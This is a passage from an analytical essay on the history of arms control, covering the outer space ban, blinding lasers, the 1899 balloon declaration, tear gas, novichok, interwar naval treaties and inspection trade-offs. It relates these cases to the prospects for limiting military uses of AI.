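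Both sides had shown at least some interest in orbiting bombs. After the cosmonaut Gherman Titov circled the Earth in August 1961, Khrushchev boasted that his rockets could carry other loads and bring them down anywhere. But an orbiting bomb was a poor weapon. It would pass within reach of a given target only at intervals, and would be expensive to maintain and difficult to keep under secure command. A missile in a silo could do the same job in about half an hour. Each government mostly wanted to be sure that the other would not try. The United States supported the resolution even though it included no means of verification, because American officials judged that their own tracking stations could detect launches and objects in orbit.

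Nobody had attacked a target from orbit, so the ban was anticipatory in that respect, but governments already knew what a nuclear explosion in space could do. On 9 July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test named Starfish Prime. Electrons from the blast became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1. The Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with that danger in August 1963, and resolution 1884 followed ten weeks later, during the same thaw after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A supporter of the crisis view could fairly argue that the resolution was partly a response to these events.

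The drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty used the Antarctic Treaty as a model. As Musto (2019) points out in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, they banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies in almost identical language. The inspection clause, however, became weaker. The United States wanted the Antarctic right to inspect freely, but the Soviet Union argued that safety required visits to be arranged in advance, and its position prevailed.

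### Blinding lasers, 1995

The ban on blinding lasers is the case closest to an ordinary weapons ban, because armies were already developing the weapon. In 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical equipment, and a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser for use against soldiers' eyesight. That October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Project Ploughshares, in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, describes the ban as a major exception to the usual pattern, in which governments ban a weapon only after seeing what it does in war.

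There was hardly any doubt about the harm blinding laser weapons would do. Doctors had treated people injured in laser accidents and knew that a burned retina does not heal. From 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross had brought together eye specialists, psychologists and military experts to consider how mass blinding would affect soldiers and the societies they came home to. Campaigners could therefore describe the injury exactly without a battlefield victim, which is seldom possible with a new technology.

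The United States had resisted a ban for years before it changed its policy in September 1995. It had reason to worry about its own troops, since lasers were becoming cheap and any opponent could use them. It also gave up very little. The protocol lets armies use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident, and it doesn't forbid research or production. Still, the United States did give up one weapon, the rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon had been about to buy and cancelled that year.

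### The balloon declaration of 1899

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The Austrians had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, with little result, and since then armies had used balloons mainly for observation.

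Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but an American officer, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons in 1899 drifted with the wind, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. A future aircraft that could be steered might strike precisely and shorten a war, and he did not want to give up such a weapon before anybody knew what it could do.

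The ban had run out by the time a second conference met in 1907. By then engineers were building airships and aeroplanes that could be steered, and Germany, France and Russia were among the states that declined to sign a renewal. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. The renewed declaration applied only if every state in a war had accepted it, so it did not restrain anyone in the First World War. As a sceptic would predict, governments banned aerial bombing when it was nearly useless and let the ban go once bombing became useful.

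### Do states ban early only what they do not want?

Trager states the sceptical position that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". In his view, governments could agree on the conventions against chemical and biological weapons because some powerful states considered these weapons less effective than others they had.

The four cases mostly support his view. The great powers gave up nothing they considered important, and the balloon ban failed once what it banned became important to them. People who cite such cases also tend to choose ones that worked, so the list cannot show how often early attempts fail.

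However, the objection is less useful for prediction than it looks. If the only sign that a state did not want a weapon is that it agreed to a ban, no case could count against the claim. Where there is evidence of what officials thought beforehand, it shows that they changed their minds. The United States went into the Antarctic conference determined to protect peaceful nuclear explosions and found within about six weeks that it had little use for them. Project Ploughshares argues that negotiating limits can itself lower the value governments place on a weapon, and notes that many armies once considered landmines and cluster bombs indispensable. States also make trades, as Washington did when it accepted a clause it disliked because the rest of the treaty was worth having. It seems more accurate to say that states ban early what they do not want very much, and that how much they want it depends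 partly on what else they can gain from the agreement.

Supporters of early rules have a better reply, which is to accept the objection and argue that it favours acting early. If governments ban only weapons they do not value, and a weapon's value can rise quickly, then the opportunity to ban it will pass. The balloon declaration supports this reading as well as the sceptical one. In 1899 many governments were willing to forbid bombing from the air for good, and eight years later several of the most important ones would not renew even a temporary ban.

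The polar regions offer another comparison. The Antarctic Treaty banned military activity on a continent that armies had barely entered. In the Arctic, as Musto notes, Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled for decades, and proposals to copy the treaty there have failed. The comparison is imperfect because parts of the Arctic are Russian and American territory, which would have made a ban difficult at any date.

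For the reply to work, the rule must also hold once states are no longer indifferent to what it bans. The Outer Space Treaty has been tested in this way twice. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that would put its warhead into a partial orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, revealed the programme in November 1967 and said that it did not violate the treaty. The Soviet Union had evidently found a use for something close to an orbital bomb, and the rule affected the design without stopping the project. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit against satellites. Armed forces now rely so heavily on satellites that the damage Starfish Prime did as a side effect has become a possible military aim. Russia denied the charge but in April vetoed a Security Council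 resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty could not prevent such a programme, but it does mean that Russia has to deny having one. Russia would not need to do so if states had agreed in 1967 to a treaty lasting only five years.

The length of an early agreement therefore matters more than it may seem to at the time. A government unsure of a weapon's future value will naturally ask for an expiry date, as Crozier did, and the balloon ban ended on a fixed date regardless of what had been learned by then. The scientists of 1975 faced similar uncertainty, but their precautions stayed in place until evidence about the danger justified a change. When a rule has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must win agreement again, just when the weapon may have become attractive.

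The reply is only somewhat encouraging for AI. Shaw and colleagues themselves say that AI already promises profits to companies and strategic advantages to states, so governments are not indifferent to the technology as a whole, though they may be closer to indifferent about particular uses. The Asilomar principle that no AI system should start a nuclear attack resembles the early bans that succeeded, because few leaders are likely to want a machine to take that decision from them. But checking what software a rival has put into its nuclear command system would be much harder than inspecting an Antarctic base or tracking a satellite.

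## The view that existing law can cover new weapons

The balloon declaration of 1899 did not last, but its wording never went out of date, because the phrase "other new methods" also covered the aeroplane.

Both views described so far assume that a new weapon needs a new rule, but they differ over when states can agree on one. Some scholars question that assumption. Lawyers often apply old rules to new devices without a conference and with little publicity. If this also works for weapons, states would not always have to choose between acting before a crisis and acting after one, because a rule written decades ago may cover a weapon on the day it appears.

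Buzas and Graham (2020), in *Emergent Flexibility in Institutional Development*, describe one way this happens. By "emergent flexibility" they mean room for change that a rule's drafters did not deliberately include and that its users discover later. They studied the UN Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose rules changed through "subsequent practice", in which the way members apply a treaty over the years becomes evidence of what it means. For example, the Charter requires Security Council decisions to have the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. This seems to mean that all five must vote in favour, but the Council has long let a resolution pass when one of them abstains, without any amendment to the text.

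All five permanent members gained something from that looser reading of the law. A state that has a new weapon wants it exempt from the old rule, while its rivals want the rule to apply. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) asks how states divided in this way come to agree on what the law means.

### Lists, general words and vague words

Canfil argues that whether existing law covers a new weapon depends on the law's wording. In Canfil's account, a text can be imprecise in two ways, whereas Abbott and colleagues treated precision as a single scale. A vague term, such as "high", has unclear limits, so two sides can defend opposite readings of it. A general term, such as "vehicle", covers a wide category, so most people will agree that the rule applies to something new that is plainly a kind of vehicle. A precise list is neither vague nor general, and it covers only what its drafters knew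 about.

He borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose that in 1885 a town wants to keep traffic out of its park. It can ban "horse-drawn carriages" or "vehicles". Either rule keeps out the carts of the day, and the carriage ban has the advantage of clearly allowing prams. A year later the first motor car arrives. The carriage ban doesn't cover it, because it has no horse, so the driver may use the park until the town passes a new rule. The vehicle ban does cover it, because a car is a vehicle. Under a vague rule, such as a ban on "disruptive traffic", the town and the driver could each make a reasonable case about whether the car was allowed.

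The difference matters more between states because under the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 international court case, states may do whatever no rule forbids. If a rule lists the weapons it bans, the owner of a new weapon can keep it while other states try to persuade that owner to accept an amendment. Under a general ban, the owner has to give the weapon up or defend itself against the charge of breaking the law.

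But a government that agrees to general wording cannot know what it is giving up. Captain Crozier had this worry about aircraft in 1899. Canfil expects states confident of keeping a technological lead to prefer narrower rules. General bans may last longer and still be harder to negotiate, a possibility his evidence does not cover.

### An experiment with 450 participants

Canfil tested the theory in a legal writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. He recruited 450 people through national security law societies at five American law schools. He calls them trained legal professionals, though only 41 per cent reported experience of legal practice and many were still students. A third were not American.

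The participants had to imagine the year 2039. An Orbital Convention, which every country has ratified, allows each of them 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has invented a new satellite, and the participants had to advise whether it counted towards the limit. Canfil varied three things in two ways each, which made eight versions of the case, and assigned people to them at random:

- **Novelty.** In one version the satellite differed from older ones only in small ways. In the other it followed a path that never exactly repeats, around the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon, so that a lawyer could ask whether it was in orbit at all.
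- **Precision.** The exact text referred to a "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass around which a satellite of a planet moves. The looser text referred to a "gravitational centerpoint" and did not mention planets.
- **Incentives.** The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and considered it a top national priority.

Each participant gave a verdict and a level of confidence, which Canfil combined into a seven-point scale from permissive to restrictive. The participants then wrote a legal brief. The median participant spent more than two hours on it.

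Given the exact text, participants readily restricted the familiar satellite but were reluctant to restrict the novel one. Canfil reports figures of 1.659 and −4.837 for these results, both very unlikely to be due to chance. They must be regression coefficients, because an average on a seven-point scale centred on zero could not be as low as −4.8. Read most naturally, his equation implies that exact wording moved answers about 1.7 points towards restriction for the familiar satellite and about 3.2 points away from it for the novel one.

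Under the looser text, participants tended to restrict both satellites. Whether they advised the inventing government or a neutral office made little difference to their verdict, but it did change their reasons. The estimated effect of working for the government on the verdict was −0.272, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government warned that a far-fetched reading would damage the government's credibility.

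This is good evidence that exact wording goes out of date. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the looser text contained two general provisions and two vague ones. Canfil reasons that if people converge despite the vague provisions, general wording must be the stronger influence. But he never tested a purely vague text, so he has to rely on earlier research for the claim that vagueness causes disputes.

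The contest, which involved a hypothetical satellite, is also limited evidence of how states behave. The contestants were trying to impress judges, including a well-known law professor, who rewarded clear and persuasive argument, but a lawyer in a defence ministry may have a superior who has already decided what to do. Canfil accepts that some governments ask lawyers only to justify a policy, or forget to consult them. He also notes that President Trump has signed an order forbidding government lawyers to contradict the president or the attorney general on the law.

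### Tear gas in Vietnam

Canfil turned to two disputes over chemical weapons to see whether states behave as his contestants did. The first began in March 1965, when news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat. The compounds were new and much stronger than those the police had traditionally used, and people at the time called them "super tear gas".

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words, forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Its drafters seem to have barely discussed tear gas, which many member states used on crowds at home. The United States had helped to write the protocol but had never ratified it.

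American officials at first expected the complaints to fade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued that tear gas was more humane than ordinary weapons. But close allies complained too, and President Johnson ordered the army to get presidential approval before using tear gas. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted to join the protocol to have more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. It reviewed the law that August and concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" was against the American reading. Only Australia and Portugal would support that reading openly. In 1975 President Ford issued an executive order renouncing the use of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the protocol.

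Canfil counts this as a success for general wording, because a short text some forty years old led a superpower to give up tear gas, which its generals considered vital for clearing tunnels. But the outcome was less clear-cut. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 1969 on whether the ban covered all such chemicals, 80 states said yes and three said no, but 36 abstained. Ford's order gave up only the first use of tear gas, with exceptions for purposes such as rescue missions. It did so as a matter of national policy, and his administration still maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas.

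Ford signed the order two years after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam, when giving up tear gas was much easier than it would have been in 1965. The protocol's broad wording let critics keep making the accusation for ten years, and without it the United States might never have had to respond. But the wording did not stop the use of tear gas while American troops were fighting in Vietnam.

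### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil presents his second case as a failure caused by too much precision. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same poison. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

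Schedule 1, the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list, is for chemicals with little or no use except as weapons. It did not include novichoks, a new kind of nerve agent that Western governments knew about by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments kept quiet during the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising the new agents.

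Other members could accuse Russia of breaking the convention despite this gap, although Canfil writes that they could not. As Costanzi and Koblentz explain, the convention's "general-purpose criterion" makes any toxic chemical a chemical weapon if somebody intends to harm people or animals with it. Chemistry World points out that the Salisbury attack was already a breach, as was the use in Syria of chlorine, which the annex does not list either. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, Britain told the convention's governing council that Russia was probably implicated in using chemical weapons.

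The corrected story supports Canfil's theory better than his own version does. One treaty contained both a general ban and a precise list. When a new poison appeared, the ban applied at once, whereas members had to negotiate a change to the list:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of novichoks |
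| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts |
| January–February 2019 | The governing council recommends the first proposal and rejects the second |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends both proposals to the full membership |
| 27 November 2019 | Members adopt both by consensus, after Russia drops one of its five parts |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force |

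The changes to the annex were adopted almost 21 months after the attack and entered into force 27 months after it. OPCW (2019), the convention's implementing body, confirmed that such changes bind all members after 180 days and do not need ratification. The process would have taken longer if each member had needed to ratify them.

Although the ban already applied, the list mattered because it determines what members must report. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that they must declare facilities working with the newly listed chemicals, report planned activities every year and accept inspections. Small research laboratories are exempt. The convention banned novichoks as weapons in advance, but its monitoring system did not cover them until after an attack. By then, several governments had known of the danger for more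 than twenty years. The crisis view explains this delay, while the existing-law view explains why the ban already applied.

Even a list of banned chemicals can be broad or narrow. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculates that the two families in the Western proposal cover at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. Members also accepted Russia's proposal to add another novichok, which has a different chemical branch, and listed it as a single substance. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that listing only that substance left a loophole, and they urged members to list its whole family.

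Four months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that was not on the amended list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says this novichok appears to have had the same kind of branch as the substance that members had listed individually. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

The general ban also covered the Navalny poisoning, but other states still could not get answers from Russia. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used a formal procedure to put four questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that, Kelle writes, did not address them. The following month 55 states repeated the request, but none demanded an inspection on Russian territory, which the convention allows. Russia denied responsibility; it did not claim that poisoning people with novichoks was lawful. Canfil's theory concerns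 disputes about what the law covers, but this dispute was about facts, which have to be investigated. Interpreting the law does not provide inspectors to do that. The Chemical Weapons Convention has them because negotiators spent years designing an inspection system, which the Geneva Protocol lacks despite its usefully broad wording.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Governments also have a routine way of applying old law to new weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own rules.

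Reviewers usually begin by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon by name or type. If not, they turn to the general rules of war. They ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target or whether it would strike civilians indiscriminately, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A weapon that fails the review may need a new design or limits on its use. A government can carry out the review before a crisis occurs and without other governments' agreement.

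That independence is also the system's weakness, because each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result. The term "unnecessary suffering" is vague in just the sense Canfil warns about. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against soldiers' eyes would not cause unnecessary suffering. Doctors and the Red Cross disagreed, and the matter was not settled until the protocol of 1995.

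Reviews also work best when a weapon stays the same after the manufacturer delivers it. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from a research programme at Harvard Law School, describes a meeting that the Red Cross held in Kyiv in April 2026. Military lawyers, officers and engineers discussed how to review weapons when many small developers produce and modify them, and when armies add AI tools that support decisions. If a unit changes a drone's software between missions, its legal adviser may have no time to examine the new version. An AI system that performs well in tests may also misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The United States argues that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. This argument relies heavily on reviews being thorough, which other governments usually have no way to check.

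## The view that power and technology decide

Sceptics think the difficulty of checking on a rival matters more than timing. They argue that neither a crisis nor foresight achieves much unless rivals can monitor the weapon and the balance of power gives them a reason to hold back. Trager makes one version of this argument, claiming that arms control does not limit the powerful. Another version is that rivals may fail to agree even on limits they both want.

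### What inspectors learn by accident

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states in arms races seldom agree to limit their weapons. Two states that match each other's weapons spend a great deal without either gaining much advantage, so both should prefer a deal. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

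Inspectors learn things they were not sent to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack it. Inspectors must therefore see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their government would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned in a war or a faster arms build-up.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret attempt to build a banned weapon costs a state 2 units and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 40. The state expects to gain 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. Keeping the deal brings it a reward of 10. It loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because the finished weapon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and inspectors discover it. If they discover failed attempts with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2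 + 0.8*p*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when this loss reaches 6, at *p* = 50 per cent.

Suppose the deal is worth 60 to the inspecting state. An attack would be worth 30 if its inspectors learned nothing, and half a unit more for each percentage point of *p*. Above 60 per cent, attacking is worth more than the deal, so any level of inspection between 50 and 60 per cent suits both sides. But if the weapon sits beside other military secrets, each point might be worth three quarters of a unit to an attacker. The safe limit then falls to 40 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent needed for a thorough inspection, so no level suits both sides.

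Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Mistrust alone would therefore not prevent agreement. But the proof assumes that a state can make inspections as thorough as necessary, which is doubtful for software.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Full access might have prevented the 2003 war, but Saddam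 had good reason to think it would help his enemies remove him first.

Officials can also use the fear of spying as an excuse. In the mid-1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. A government's stated worries about secrecy are therefore imperfect evidence of how severe the trade-off is.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

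In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain which technologies make the trade-off worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. It is high for a battleship, with its armour and heavy guns, and low for a uranium enrichment plant, which can supply either a power station or a bomb. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

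They sorted 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which made 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Early satellites, long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: states accept close inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

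States tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most military activity. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Five of their cases fall in this zone, and of these only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

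Satellites moved into the dead zone between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident it could recognise a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would probably have been much harder to agree ten years later.

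The two governments cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s without a treaty, so restraint was possible even if the technology ruled out a verified ban.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. The code may be the only sign that a system is military, and a state that opened its code to inspectors might expose many other weapons and products that rely on similar code. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, since other states can observe it from outside. But states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

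This forecast is less well supported than their findings about the past. They left enabling technologies such as electricity out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves. The same rule would probably exclude AI as a whole, although particular uses of it, such as armed drones, would qualify.

### Desirability and feasibility

Governments may not want to limit a weapon even if it is easy to monitor. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) therefore separates the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people think it is, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability. Military value counts most. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective.

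Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether other states can verify that they do, and how many states have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth tested these criteria against attempts ranging from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They mark six of the 44 entries in their summary as failures, including the medieval popes' ban on crossbows. Complete bans held up better in war than rules that allowed a weapon for some purposes. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany never used poison gas against each other. At first they also avoided bombing each other's cities, while still bombing military targets. That restraint broke down after German bombers lost their way at night in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

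Governments mostly hold back because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The balance of power also affects which agreements are feasible. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they applied in peacetime and only two governments had to agree. Some of these treaties broke down once other countries mattered more. In 2001 the United States announced it was leaving the treaty on missile defences because of North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China.

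These criteria are more useful for explaining the past than for forecasting. Scharre and Lamberth put military value first but do not otherwise say how much each criterion counts, so anyone who knows the outcome can usually find one that fits it. Military value is also hard to judge in advance. When Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts.

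### Battleships and submarines between the wars

The years after the First World War allow a better comparison, because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon after the same catastrophe. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid an expensive arms race. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

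The treaty had no inspections and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. A government might hide a little excess tonnage, but the British Admiralty did not think this would matter much.

Armies and air forces were harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France would not accept limits on land or air forces without inspections. Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Talks on these forces continued into the 1930s and produced nothing.

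The war may explain why governments wanted limits, but not why they limited battleships and left out bombers. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that only the ships were easy to monitor from outside, fits this difference well.

The naval limits ended because Japan no longer accepted the balance of power they had fixed. Monitoring was not the problem, since battleships were still easy to count. Governments extended the limits to smaller warships in London in 1930, but Japan had long resented its lower ratio. It withdrew from the talks on renewing the treaties, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

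The rules on submarine warfare failed because submarine crews could hardly follow them. Under traditional maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and provide for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its stealth, and it had no room for another ship's crew. In the First World War, German submarine crews at first followed the law. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in which its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. It limited these attacks at times after American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, and the United States entered the war in April.

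Governments therefore understood the problem when they met in Washington. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused. The London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 restated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow those rules. Within weeks he allowed exceptions, because Britain was arming its merchant ships and they could radio a submarine's position to the British navy. In December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

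This case is strong evidence for the sceptics. The submarine rules followed a disaster, drew on years of experience and bound the states that accepted them, but they still collapsed early in the next war. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have worked better, which would mean that the governments' choice of rule mattered too. That seems optimistic, because the peace treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany to have any submarines, and Germany began building them again in 1935.

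### Gray's paradox

In his 1992 book *House of Cards*, the British-American strategist Colin Gray concluded from failures like these that arms control is available only when states least need it. Friendly states can easily agree on limits but have little use for them, while the hostility that makes limits necessary also prevents agreement.

Some American analysts apply the same reasoning today. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, named after the subtitle of Gray's book, Trachtenberg (2025) calls it wishful to think that limits could solve the problem of deterring both Russia and China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, adds that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Rivals may also be afraid to open talks. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a government that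 seems eager for arms control may prompt its rival to demand concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine.

Gray was probably right about the extremes, but many rivalries fall between them. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies in 1972, when they agreed to limit their long-range missiles. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, finds from a range of past experience that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones. This may be because, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, enemies who can monitor each other safely do not need to trust each other.

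### How the conditions change

One can accept most of the sceptical argument without its pessimism, because the conditions for restraint change. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so observers could tell them apart.

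Negotiators can also reduce the trade-off deliberately. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would see secret American technology. Between 1985 and 1987 the Americans worked out a narrower plan, in which inspectors would watch one missile factory using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. This plan and a change of mind among Soviet leaders made the 1987 treaty possible.

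Domestic politics can matter as much as equipment. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control more likely. An international crisis may also make it more likely by changing what governments fear, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962.

Power and technology therefore restrict when states can agree, but do not determine exactly when they will. Where monitoring is impossible or too dangerous, neither a disaster nor an early warning is likely to produce a verified limit. Once monitoring becomes possible, whether states use the opportunity may depend on a shock or a determined government. They can also lose the opportunity, as happened with satellites.

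Scharre and Lamberth consider several ways to make limits on AI easier to monitor. Inspectors could examine software, but a state could update it as soon as they left. States could instead limit features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones whatever software they run. They could also control the specialised chips that AI systems need, an approach that some proposed agreements on frontier AI also rely on. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth noted that the supply of advanced chips depended on a few bottlenecks, but that China and the United States were both building up their own production. If chip-making spreads, governments that wait may lose one of the few practical ways to check compliance with a limit on AI.

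## The case for informal agreements

A treaty on chip controls, or on any other verified limit on AI, would take years to negotiate, so some specialists want governments to deal with a new technology informally at first. Informal agreements are already common practice. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties in American foreign policy and include many of the most important recent deals.

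### Speed, revision and exit

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose informal agreements to settle a matter quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, and keep the freedom to revise or abandon the agreement. A treaty is more credible because a state publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it.

To show how long treaties take, Lipson cites figures from Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency in the 1980s. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took eight years, which must include time before formal talks began in 1958. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than three years and SALT I more than two. SALT II, a further limit on American and Soviet long-range weapons, took seven, and the US Senate never approved it. Treaties need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which is hard to get even when a president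 pushes for it. In 1978, one of the Panama Canal treaties passed by a single vote.

SALT II then survived for some years as an informal agreement. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, confirmed this policy in May 1982. Each government accused the other of violations, but the United States did not exceed the overall limits until late 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired.

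Informal agreements can also help because they can be kept secret. In the informal agreement that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States privately told the Soviet Union that it expected to remove its ageing missiles from Turkey. It could hardly have put that in a treaty, which it would have had to publish and defend in the Senate. Secret promises are no use for building a norm, however, because other states cannot join them or object when someone breaks them.

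The freedom to leave matters most when nobody knows what a technology will be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a one in four chance that a new weapon will prove decisive. The government gains 10 from a mutual ban if the weapon proves unimportant, but loses 40 if it proves decisive. The expected value is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, so the government refuses a ban it cannot leave. If it can leave when the weapon proves decisive, and lose only 5, the expected value rises to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25, and it joins.

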